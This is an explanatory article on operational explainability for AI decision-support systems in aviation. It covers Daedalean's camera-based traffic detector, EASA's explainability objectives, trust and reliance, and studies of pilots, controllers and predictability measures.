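# Operational explainability for AI decision support: predicting behaviour, building trust and monitoring confidence

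## What operational explainability is

Operational explainability is an AI system's ability to give the person working with it, the operator, understandable information about how it reached an output, what it will do next and how far to rely on it. The operator may be a pilot, an air traffic controller, an intelligence analyst or a doctor. Most of these systems are decision support systems, which inform or recommend while a person decides or can overrule them. Civil aviation has the most detailed guidance on the subject, chiefly from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

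A pilot is flying a light aircraft by eye on a clear afternoon, with no controller watching for conflicts. A box appears on the display around a speck near the horizon, with the label "fixed-wing" and the number 0.6. The pilot looks out and sees nothing there. The pilot can't tell from the display alone whether to turn. If the speck is an aircraft on a converging course, the pilot should turn now, but if it is a bird or a mark on the lens, turning adds work and may bring the aircraft closer to other traffic.

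Daedalean, a Swiss company, has built a system of this kind and studied it with EASA. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The boxes with numbers in the scene above are a simplification. They appear on Daedalean's internal demonstration screen, which is not a proposed cockpit display. A pilot would see traffic symbols and possibly a small cut-out picture of each target.

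### From the camera to the cockpit

Many aircraft already carry a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which finds other aircraft only if they carry compatible equipment. Daedalean's system supplements it by finding aircraft that do not. The chain has five steps:

1. A camera on the nose takes 12-megapixel colour images at a fixed rate. A real installation would probably have several cameras.
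2. Conventional software masks the parts of the image that show the pilot's own aircraft, normalises the colour values and cuts the image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels.
3. A convolutional neural network, a type of model well suited to images, processes each tile and puts out a set of boxes, each of which should correspond to one airborne object.
4. A tracker, again conventional software, links the boxes from successive images into tracks, one for each object.
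5. The aircraft's detect-and-avoid system merges these tracks with the TCAS data and sends the result to the cockpit display.

The network in step 3 is a detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in an image. For each box, it gives the position of the top-left corner, the width and the height. It also gives a category, such as fixed-wing, rotorcraft or drone, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

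The score usually comes from a longer list of numbers. The network computes a raw value *v* for every category, plus one for "no object". A function called softmax then converts these values into numbers that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*v*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ⱼ)

The category with the largest *p* becomes the label, and that *p* can serve as the score. Cima and colleagues illustrate this with four example outputs. The last column shows the value for the presence of any object, which is 1 minus the "no object" value.

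| Output | Fixed-wing | Rotorcraft | Drone | Unknown | No object | Any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Output 2 would be labelled "fixed-wing" with a score of only 0.4, although the score for the presence of some object is 0.8. A pilot trying to avoid a collision cares more about whether something is there than about its type. In output 3, the network does not distinguish an aeroplane from a helicopter at all, but the score for the presence of some object is 0.9. A single number on a display could therefore be the score for the object's type or the score for the presence of any object, and the designer has to choose which to show.

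Scores can add up to 1 without being good probabilities. They are calibrated if, for example, outputs with a score of 0.6 are right six times in ten, and only testing can show whether they are. Engineers separately measure how closely a box fits the object, using intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

The tracker processes the network's output before the pilot sees it. It opens a tentative track for a new box and passes it on only after promoting it to a confirmed track. If the network misses the object in some images, the tracker can extrapolate its path from earlier ones. This reduces false alarms and gaps, but it also means a symbol may mark a place where the network found nothing in the latest image. About once a second, the system sends out each track's category, relative position, size and time to collision, with the uncertainties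 and whether the position is measured or extrapolated. Cima and colleagues suggest that showing pilots this last distinction, together with the confidence, would give them useful context. Colour coding is one way to show it.

### Explanations for operators and for engineers

In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA defines AI explainability as a system's ability to give a person understandable, reliable and relevant information about how it produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. An explanation is the information given on a particular occasion.

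The agency then divides explainability by audience. Operational explainability is for the "end user", which is what the aviation documents call the operator. Development and post-operations explainability is for the engineers who build the system, the authorities who approve it, the staff who maintain it and the investigators who examine an accident. These people want a detailed view of how the system works internally, and they look for causal links between input and output, bias in the data, and regions of the input where the model performs badly.

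An error by Daedalean's network, which marked a traffic cone as a helicopter, illustrates the difference. The training images had included the R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly triangular part, similar in outline to a cone. An engineer wants to know which pixels triggered the detection and whether the network makes the same mistake with every cone. The engineer can spend days on this, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output, may help. A pilot with a false helicopter on the display has only seconds to respond and cannot retrain the network. The pilot needs just enough information to reject this output, which a cropped image of the cone would provide.

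More information does not always make an explanation better. Cima and colleagues point out that one could explain any output of a neural network by going through the millions of computations behind it, but hardly anyone would understand the output better. Whether an explanation is understandable depends on the recipient's expertise and the time available.

The cut-out picture helps the pilot confirm or reject a detection, but when the network misses an aircraft, there is no box to cut out. A missed aircraft may be more dangerous than a false detection, since it can end in a collision, and it is arguably harder to explain.

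### Where the idea came from

Researchers have worked for decades on explaining computer reasoning to users, but DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has strongly influenced the current work. DARPA announced its Explainable AI programme in 2016 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to produce models that people could understand, without a large loss of performance, and to help users trust those models appropriately and manage them well. It was intended for people who depend on a system's output, such as an analyst deciding which of its findings to pass on.

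EASA made explainability one of the building blocks of its first AI roadmap, in 2020. It consulted the public on its first concept paper from April to June 2021 and published the paper that December. The second issue of the paper moved operational explainability into the chapter on human factors and left explainability for engineers with the methods for assuring the model. The move makes sense because an explanation can describe a model accurately and still be useless to a pilot in a busy cockpit.

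The concept papers are not binding law. In June EASA (2026) released a third issue for comment, which extends the guidance to operations where the human user is remote or absent. EASA is developing formal rules separately, and has proposed a first set of specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet published its responses in September, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

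### EASA's levels of AI

How much explanation an operator needs depends partly on how much the system does by itself. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels:

- Level 0, non-decisional information automation: the AI gathers and analyses information without direct interaction with an end user and without a link to decision-making.
- Level 1, augmentation and assistance: the AI supports a person in acquiring information, analysing it or deciding.
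- Level 2, human-AI cooperation or collaboration: the system takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight.
- Level 3, advanced automation: the system may run operations with little or no human intervention in real time.

The 2024 concept paper also splits Level 1 into Level 1A, which augments what a person perceives, and Level 1B, which helps the person choose a decision or an action. EASA gives improved visual traffic detection as an example of Level 1A. It sees no need there for explanations beyond what existing cockpit design rules require, because the pilot's job does not change. The agency asks for specific explanations from Level 1B upwards, where a system might recommend a diversion airport.

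This reasoning holds only if pilots keep working as before. In their safety analysis of the Daedalean system, Cima and colleagues explicitly assume that having the system on board does not make flight crews less alert to dangerous traffic. On that basis they classify a total failure without warning to the crew as "major" when no other aircraft poses a threat and as "hazardous" when one does. If pilots came to look out of the window less, the same failure would be more dangerous than the analysis allows. How much users rely on a system can therefore matter even at the lowest level of assistance.

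### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, is the standard account of that question. It treats trust as an attitude, in which a person expects the automation to help them reach a goal when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on how well it performs the task in the conditions at hand. Reliance is the operator's behaviour, which may be to accept, check or reject an output.

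Trust influences how much people rely on a system but does not fully determine it. A pilot busy with the radio may rely on a display they only half trust because they have no time to look for other aircraft themselves. Another pilot may trust the display and still keep looking out, from habit or training.

Over-reliance means accepting outputs that are wrong. For example, a pilot might turn away from an aircraft that does not exist, or assume there is no traffic nearby because the display shows none. Under-reliance means rejecting outputs that are right, such as dismissing a correct warning after a run of false ones. Lee and See link too much trust to misuse of automation and too little to disuse, terms they take from earlier work by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. EASA also warns that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little.

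Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones, which is more demanding than accepting the right proportion of outputs. If an aircraft detection system is right nine times in ten and a pilot accepts nine of its ten detections, the pilot may still have rejected a real aircraft and accepted a false one.

The glossary of EASA's 2024 concept paper describes reliance as a state in which the user chooses to depend on the system or to trust it, so the term covers both behaviour and attitude. Researchers who test explanations need to separate the two. A questionnaire can show that people trust a system more after reading an explanation, but to find out whether they rely on it better, researchers have to watch what people do when the system is right and when it is wrong.

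An explanation should not always increase trust. EASA lists "building trust" among the operator's reasons for wanting explanations, but notes that a message about a malfunction will not raise trust in the system. Cima and colleagues also warn designers that explanation techniques applied blindly may give people unfounded confidence.

### Three needs of an operator

According to EASA, operators need explainability partly to trust the AI, anticipate what it will do, and understand its decisions and actions. The agency also counts feedback on the system's confidence and operating conditions as part of operational explainability. Someone who has to act on an output therefore needs to predict the system's behaviour, trust it as far as it deserves, and know its confidence level for that output.

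Prediction depends on the operator's mental model, their own picture of how the system works and when it fails. The Daedalean system is meant for daylight and good visibility, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset. These limits are part of its operational design domain, the conditions its designers built it for and to which their performance claims apply. Even within that domain, a dark helicopter is harder to detect against a dark background than against a bright sky. A pilot who knows this can search dark backgrounds, such as a hillside, themselves.

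Deserved trust depends on how well the system actually performs. A pilot may have good reason to trust the detector over open country at noon and much less reason when the sun is shining into the camera, even if the display looks the same.

The third need concerns individual outputs. The pilot cannot tell from general knowledge of the detector whether this speck is an aircraft, and the confidence score is the most direct information the system can offer on that. To use a score of 0.6, the pilot has to know whether it refers to the presence of an object or to its type, and how often outputs with that score are right.

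## What an operator needs to be told, and when

The designer of an AI system has to decide what to tell the operator about an output, in how much detail and when. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA divides this decision into five attributes of an explanation: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. It attaches eight objectives to these attributes, addressed to the "applicant", the company seeking approval for the system.

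| Objective | Attribute | What the designer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | All five | Work out what explanation each output needs, if the output matters to the operator's task |
| EXP-11 | Understandability | Present explanations clearly and without ambiguity |
| EXP-12 | Relevance | Choose content that lets the operator judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
| EXP-13 | Level of abstraction | Fit the amount of detail to the task, the situation, the operator's expertise and their trust in the system |
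| EXP-14 | Level of abstraction | Let the operator adjust the detail, if the system allows customisation |
| EXP-15 | Timeliness | Decide when the explanation becomes available, given the time pressure and the effect on the operation |
| EXP-16 | Timeliness | Let the operator ask for an explanation, or for more detail |
| EXP-17 | Validity | Make sure the explanation is valid |

EXP-11 requires the operator to perceive the explanation correctly, understand it during their task and be able to act on it. The bare "0.6" on the traffic display does not meet this requirement because it is ambiguous.

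EXP-12 comes with a list of things that a relevant explanation might contain. Suppose a passenger falls ill and an AI assistant recommends landing at a nearer airport. The explanation could include:

- the goal, which here is to reach a hospital quickly;
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training, for example that its data came from short flights within Europe;
- the reasoning, either as a series of steps or as the weight of each factor, such as flying time counting for more than runway length;
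- the circumstances the system took into account, such as wind, fuel and weather;
- any trade-off it made between risk, cost and operational needs;
- the sources of its data.

The last item matters most in a cockpit with two pilots. They may have weather information from different sources, with different values and levels of confidence, and EASA wants both to work from the same data.

EASA suggests no method for meeting EXP-17, which may be the hardest of the objectives to meet because an explanation can be clear and relevant but wrong about why the system made its recommendation. If the assistant gives short flying time as its main reason when the main reason was runway length, the pilot will check the flying time, find it correct and accept the recommendation. The pilot cannot discover the mismatch, so engineers have to look for it before the system enters service by comparing the explanations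 with what the model computes.

### Detail and mental effort

A detailed explanation may improve the operator's understanding, but it takes effort to absorb and can slow them down in an emergency. A very short one may leave them unsure what the system is doing. EASA therefore asks designers to balance detail against mental effort, and expects the balance to shift with the circumstances. A novice may need reasons that an experienced controller does not. The explanation should be concise under time pressure and can be fuller when the workload is low.

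The designer can fix a default level of detail, the operator can choose a setting beforehand, or the system can adapt the level to the situation within limits fixed during design. But a default will suit some operators badly, a setting chosen on the ground may be wrong for a later emergency, and a display that changes by itself gives the operator one more thing to keep track of.

EASA also expects trust to affect how much detail operators want. Those who trust the system may accept a shorter explanation, while those with little trust may ask for more. This is plausible, but it would be risky to set the level of detail by trust, because operators who trust the system too much would get the least information and are the most likely to accept a wrong output.

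### Timing: an AI system that lowers the wheels

EASA illustrates timing with an AI system that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage by itself, which adds drag and changes how the aircraft flies. The example covers only the warning before the system acts, but EASA's other advice on timing can be applied to the same case.

The first explanation comes in training, possibly months before the flight. Pilots learn, for instance, that the system lowers the wheels on approach once the aircraft is below a certain height and speed, so when it happens in flight they can work out the reason themselves. EASA calls this "latent explainability". It also suggests telling crews before a flight about any settings their airline has changed.

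The system informs the crew shortly before the wheels move, and may require them to acknowledge the message. This avoids startling them and gives them time to react, for example if they have just decided to abandon the landing. EASA generally advises that the more information concerns short-term steps, the more it should come before the action.

While the wheels are coming down, the crew can use information about longer-term consequences. The display might show that the system is lowering the wheels to land on the planned runway, not just to slow the aircraft.

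After the system lowers the wheels, the display confirms that they are down, and the pilot can ask why the system acted when it did. If an engine fails in the meantime, the system should delay the explanation, because EASA sees no benefit in explaining an action in real time when the situation is time-critical.

A warning takes time, though, and a system may act because little time is left. The crew then has to depend mostly on what they learned in training.

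### Explaining a detection

EASA does not ask for special explanations from a traffic display, but the five attributes are useful for examining what Daedalean's detector could show a pilot.

A zoomed image of the target does well on most of them. It requires no technical knowledge and directly helps the pilot judge whether an aircraft is really there. It is also valid in a limited sense, since it shows what the camera recorded but not why the network called the object an aircraft. Seeing what the camera recorded is usually enough for avoiding a collision.

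The image shows the least detail when the pilot has the most time to study it. A 12-megapixel image is about 4,000 pixels wide. If the lens covers 60 degrees, an aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan is about 13 pixels across at a range of 3 kilometres, and enlarging those pixels adds no detail. Two aircraft flying head-on at 100 knots each would close that distance in about 29 seconds. At 1 kilometre the target is about 38 pixels across and much easier to recognise, but only 10 seconds remain. The pilot also has to look down at a screen to study the image, when the best check may be to look outside in the direction the symbol indicates.

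The second explanation, which Cima and colleagues recommend, marks each track point as detected or extrapolated. It matters most when the other aircraft turns while the network is missing it, because the symbol then keeps to the old path and moves steadily away from the real aircraft. A hollow symbol for extrapolated points would warn the pilot with almost no reading. This only works if pilots have learned what the marking means, so part of the explanation is given in training. On an extrapolated track, the most recent zoomed image comes from an earlier moment, and the display should make that clear.

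### Explaining a missed aircraft

A non-detection is harder to explain because an empty patch of screen can have several causes. There may be no aircraft, or it may be outside the camera's field of view or hidden by cloud. The network may have processed the right part of the image but given "no object" the highest value. Or it may have detected the aircraft, but the tracker still needs more detections to confirm the track.

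EASA's objectives fit this case poorly. EXP-10 and EXP-17 apply to each output relevant to the task, and a missed aircraft produces no output on the display. EXP-16 lets the operator ask for an explanation, but pilots can only ask about an aircraft if they already suspect that it exists. They might see one through the window and ask why the display doesn't show it, but the more dangerous case is when they haven't seen it either.

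A designer can explain where and when the system is likely to miss an aircraft. The display could show which part of the sky the cameras cover. Pilot training can include difficult backgrounds, such as dark hillsides. The system can also warn of unsafe operating conditions, which EASA asks for in a separate objective on monitoring. The pilot still cannot tell from any of this whether an undetected aircraft is ahead. Investigators can learn more afterwards if the system kept the images and the network's raw values.

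### What air traffic controllers asked for

Designers have often built explanations first and shown them to operators later. ARTIMATION, a European research project, showed controllers an AI system's solution to a conflict between aircraft in three ways: alone, with a map of good and bad alternatives, or with a storyboard that included a timeline. Controllers preferred the version with no explanation. The project also charted the factors behind predicted take-off delays, a reasonable way to provide the "weights" on EASA's list, but controllers objected that the chosen factors had little operational relevance.

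Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, recount these results but begin instead by asking controllers what they would want explained. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system detects a conflict and proposes turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. The researchers then went through 11 goals a controller might have at that point, such as checking safety or settling a disagreement with the system. For each goal, they asked whether the controller would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation.

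All eight controllers wanted explanations to help them write a report afterwards, and seven wanted them to justify the decision to a supervisor. Six wanted them to learn from the system, and six to understand why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. When they disagreed with the advice, half either did not need an explanation or were undecided. When the advice matched their own assessment, seven did not need one.

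The controllers also ranked the goals by importance. Safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5, while reports and communication with supervisors came last, at 9.25 and 9.5. Controllers therefore most wanted explanations for the goals they considered least important, which mostly arise after the event. The eight controllers' rankings varied too much for the overall differences to be statistically significant (p = 0.098), but their reasons support the low ranking of reports, which they described as work for managers with no direct effect on how well they handle live traffic.

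When the controllers imagined doubting an unfamiliar system, five of the eight said an explanation was unnecessary, contrary to EASA's expectation about trust. One pointed out that someone who distrusts the system will distrust its explanation too. Another said it would take a more detailed explanation to convince them, which is closer to EASA's view.

For live traffic, they suggested a "Why?" button that shows a short text or highlights the relevant aircraft on the radar screen. They also wanted the option to switch explanations off, and one thought keywords could replace full sentences. One preferred text or pictures to speech, which is easy to mishear. For later review, they wanted more detail, linked to a replay of the radar picture. These requests fit EXP-14 and EXP-16 well, since both objectives leave the amount of explanation to the operator.

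The controllers were describing an imaginary system, so their answers are evidence of what controllers expect to want, which may not be what would help them.

### What helped pilots choose an airport

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, observed operators at work. They asked 32 professional pilots from four German airlines to fly an Airbus A320 in a desktop simulator, with a tablet that helped them choose an airport for a diversion, a landing somewhere other than the planned destination. Each pilot used one of four versions of the tablet software:

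- The baseline version appeared only in an emergency and showed a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel.
- The recommendation version ranked the airports in an emergency and suggested up to three. It showed its criteria, let pilots edit them and marked in yellow or red any that an airport barely met or failed.
- The continuous version gave no recommendations. It marked possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight and adjusted the markings when an emergency occurred.
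- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula rather than machine learning, but the formula used so many criteria that it was still hard to see why one airport ranked above another.

Each pilot faced an engine failure, then a passenger's heart attack, then the closure of Hamburg airport. In the third scenario, the software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. It did not take traffic into account, and other flights bound for Hamburg would be going there too. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering traffic.

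| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendation | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between the recommendation version and the baseline was statistically significant (p = 0.02). With eight pilots in each group, the study was too small to establish whether continuous support is safer than recommendations. But it shows that experienced pilots can overlook an important factor when the software leaves it out, even with the criteria on the screen. The researchers had told every pilot beforehand that the AI considered only the factors in the table. In EASA's terms, the pilots had received the latent explanation, but most of those with the recommendation version did not use it.

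The markings also influenced pilots. The software showed slightly wet runways in red, including the one at Berlin. Pilots with the baseline version dismissed the wet runway in a few words or did not mention it. Many of those who saw it in red found it hard to ignore, although they judged it harmless. The information was correct, but the colour made the problem look more serious than it was, which is a failure of understandability.

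Continuous support helped most when the pilots' preparation matched the emergency. Before the heart attack, several pilots had used the hints to pick an airport in case of an emergency. In that scenario, pilots with the combined version decided on average 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.07). They could use the recommendation to confirm a plan they already had, whereas the others had to check it from scratch. After the engine failure, pilots decided on average 85 to 119 seconds faster with the three AI versions than with the baseline. The airport closure put no one under time pressure, and the versions did not differ significantly.

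In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having a lot of information quickly in one place, which even the baseline version offered. Their questions about the system were mostly about what its figures included. Seventeen wanted to know, for example, whether the flying time covered the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Four asked how the system weighted its criteria, and three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. Better column headings could answer some of these questions, but the questions still suggest that, of the items on EASA's list, the circumstances and the data matter more to pilots than the weights.

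### The rules and proposals in 2026

Like the rest of the concept paper, EXP-10 to EXP-17 are not binding. Two newer EASA texts cover the same matters, and both are proposals.

EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes specifications for trustworthy AI that would give explainability a place in a regulatory framework. It covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA describes operational explainability as a key means of ensuring that operators understand a system's limits and can step in safely. The proposal would also prohibit safety-related systems from learning during operation, so the explanations pilots receive in training would stay true until the next documented update.

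The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position in the same article. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or trace their inputs, processing and decisions. A zoomed image would not meet that standard because it does not explain the network's processing. EASA divides explanations by audience and assigns that kind to engineers and investigators.

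The second text is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, dated 3 June 2026. EASA took comments on it until 12 August. It covers more AI techniques, including reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and extends the guidance to Level 3. Issue 02 had already outlined what operators would need at that level. A person who can still override the system needs enough explanation to decide whether to do so, but operational explainability no longer applies once there is no operator.

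Unlike the two proposals, the EU's AI Act is law. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's accuracy, its limits and the known circumstances that may create risks. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. A good manual could largely satisfy Article 13, but meeting Article 14 depends on what a person can do while the system is running.

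The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for those that are part of products already regulated under other EU safety laws. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a postponement, and in 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

When a cockpit display has to comply depends on EU aviation rules, not on either date. Article 108 requires the EU to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes those rules for safety-related AI in aircraft and air traffic management. Articles 13 and 14 will therefore reach pilots and controllers through specifications such as those in the 2025 proposal, once EASA has completed them and linked them to the rules for each area of aviation.

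## Predicting what the system will do

An operator who knows what to expect from an AI system notices sooner when it does something else. For example, a pilot who sees an aircraft through the window and expects the detector to mark it will know that the display is incomplete if no symbol appears. A pilot who also knows where the detector performs poorly can look there without waiting for a symbol. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for DARPA's Explainable AI programme, lists predictability among the rules for machines that work in teams with people, because team members can only coordinate if they can anticipate each other's actions.

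Prediction covers three abilities:

- predicting the next output, such as which airport a diversion assistant will recommend;
- predicting errors, such as knowing that the recommendation will be poor when many other flights are diverting too;
- predicting the effect of a change, such as whether the assistant would still recommend Hanover if the wind there doubled.

An operator can have one of these abilities without the others. In the simulator study with the Hamburg closure, a pilot could easily have guessed that the software would recommend Hanover, the usual alternative, and still have overlooked the traffic there.

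### Scoring an operator's forecasts

Researchers can measure all three abilities by asking the operator to predict what the system will do and comparing the prediction with what it does. To test whether the operator can predict errors, they ask whether the output will be right. To test whether the operator can predict the effect of a change, they show an input with its output, alter one detail of the input and ask the operator to predict the new output.

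The simplest score is the share of forecasts that are exactly right, but it is not very informative when the system has many options. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) asked 86 people to forecast an AI agent's moves in a version of noughts and crosses with 36 squares and four in a row to win. On four successive forecasts, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people named the right square. The fourth was easy because the agent could win at once. On the second, 62% of participants chose the same wrong square, which the agent ranked among its four best. Their forecasts still score the same as those of people who chose a hopeless square.

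Koujalgi and colleagues therefore use the agent's own scores to give credit for near misses:

- Loss in value is *V*(chosen) − *V*(forecast), where *V* is the value the system gives to an option.
- Loss in rank is the number of places between the two options in the system's ranking.
- Graded rank turns the ranking into school grades. In the board game, the top four squares earned an A and the next four a B.
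- Modified rank-biased overlap compares two whole rankings, with more weight on the top places. The second ranking can come from a group of people, by counting how many forecast each option. A score of 1 means full agreement.

Suppose an assistant scores four airports 80, 75, 40 and 10 in each of four emergencies and recommends the highest-scoring one. Two pilots predict its recommendation each time.

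| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Points of the airports they forecast | 80, 80, 10, 10 | 80, 75, 75, 75 |
| Exact forecasts | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Mean loss in value | 35 | 3.75 |
| Mean loss in rank | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Pilot A's plain accuracy is twice Pilot B's, but Pilot B does better on both of the other measures. Pilot B always names an airport that the assistant rates highly, while Pilot A twice names the one it rates lowest.

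Giving credit for near misses in prediction can also be misleading. If a collision-avoidance system gives a left turn 51 points and a right turn 49, a pilot who predicts a right turn loses only two points but expects the aircraft to turn in the opposite direction from the one it will take. Someone who knows the task has to decide which near misses are harmless. The measures also work only for systems that score their options, as a detector scores its categories.

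In the board game, there was one significant difference between groups with different explanations under the new measures, up from none. People who had one pair of charts did worse than the rest on the first forecast (p = 0.04), but one such result among several tests is weak evidence. Koujalgi and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 124 people forecast which of four areas an agent would attack, and found no significant differences. Neither experiment showed that explanations make people better at forecasting.

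### The transparency model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model of what a display should tell an operator about an AI agent. They started from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Their model has three matching levels of information, which are unrelated to EASA's levels of AI:

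1. The agent's current state, goals and proposed action. A diversion assistant might show "Divert to Hanover".
2. Its reasoning and the constraints it considered, such as "shortest flying time to a long enough runway".
3. The outcome it projects, with the likelihood of success and any uncertainty, such as "landing in 18 minutes; headwind uncertain".

Chen and colleagues suggest that operators may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome when time is short. They expected extra information to add to operators' workload, though a well-designed display could limit the increase.

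*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested these levels with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a plan and offered a backup. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of each eight missions, outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent, made the recommended plan wrong.

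The first display showed only the plan. The second added the agent's reasoning, such as how speed and sensor coverage affected the choice. The third added uncertainty, such as a note that the effect of fog on speed was unknown. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, gives the results for the second and third displays. The results for the first can be worked out from the gains it reports.

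| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

An operator who accepted every recommendation would have been right in five of the eight missions (62.5%). Across both columns, participants were right in about 68% of missions when shown only the plan, 80% when also shown the reasoning and 86% when shown the uncertainty as well. The reasoning helped with both correct and incorrect plans, while the uncertainty helped almost entirely with incorrect ones. Participants took no longer to decide, and their workload did not rise.

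Later experiments were less consistent. In one that Bhaskara reviews, Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy with an agent that suggested route changes. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave its reason, such as dense fog in the area. When it also stated how old that information was, the number of wrong suggestions they accepted rose again. The extra detail seems to have made the message ambiguous.

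These experiments also provide less evidence about prediction than the model might suggest. Bhaskara points out that researchers had not directly tested whether the displays improved operators' mental models. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, participants could already see the agent's plan and had to compare it with information the agent had not considered. This tested their ability to check an output, which someone could do well without being able to forecast the next plan.

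### Predictable models with unnoticed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, on whether being able to predict a model's output makes its mistakes easier to catch. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplied features of the apartment, such as its floor area, by fixed weights and added up the results. Some people saw a version with two features and others a version with eight. Within each group, half saw the weights and half saw only the predicted price. The predictions were the same in every condition, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

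In the first experiment, participants studied ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they predicted what price the model would give, saw the model's price, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting the prices it would give. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. On the unusual apartments, people who saw the weights corrected the model less than people who did not.

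A person can see from the weights how much the model adds for another bathroom, but needs some knowledge of housing to recognize that this makes no sense for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights also overloaded people, so they missed the odd combination. Two of their later experiments support this. When participants gave their own estimate before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When participants saw a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

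The participants were members of the public estimating prices, and a professional might spot an odd case without help. Still, the note that helped them did not explain how the model worked, and only pointed out a feature of the apartment that was already on the screen.

### Feeling able to predict a system

Operators may also misjudge how well they can forecast. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) compared people's forecasts of a system's output with how well they felt they could forecast it. The system labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. It made systematic mistakes, such as labelling "Wasn't good..." as positive. The 200 participants studied 20 examples, half of them labelled wrongly, then forecast the labels of new sentences. Afterwards they rated statements such as "The system behaves in a predictable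 manner".

Some participants saw how much each word had counted, either as coloured highlighting or as a bar chart. Both contained the same information, but highlighting made people feel better able to predict the system than bar charts did. Neither significantly affected how many forecasts were right. Some participants could also type in their own sentences to test the effect of a change. About a fifth never did, and using the feature did not significantly improve forecasts.

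For two other groups, Schuff and colleagues added random noise to the word scores. These participants made clearly worse forecasts but did not feel less able to predict the system. Across the whole study, how able people felt to predict the system was almost uncorrelated with their share of correct forecasts (r = 0.05). In a more flexible analysis, however, people who felt more able made moderately better forecasts, and people who trusted the system more made worse ones.

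Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of each review and mistook it for knowledge of the system. A separate study used coloured shapes with arbitrary labels, so participants had no opinion of their own to rely on, and their ratings did reflect how predictable the system was. If this explanation is right, expertise could make the problem worse. A pilot who can plainly see an aircraft may assume the detector will mark it, without having learned anything about the detector.

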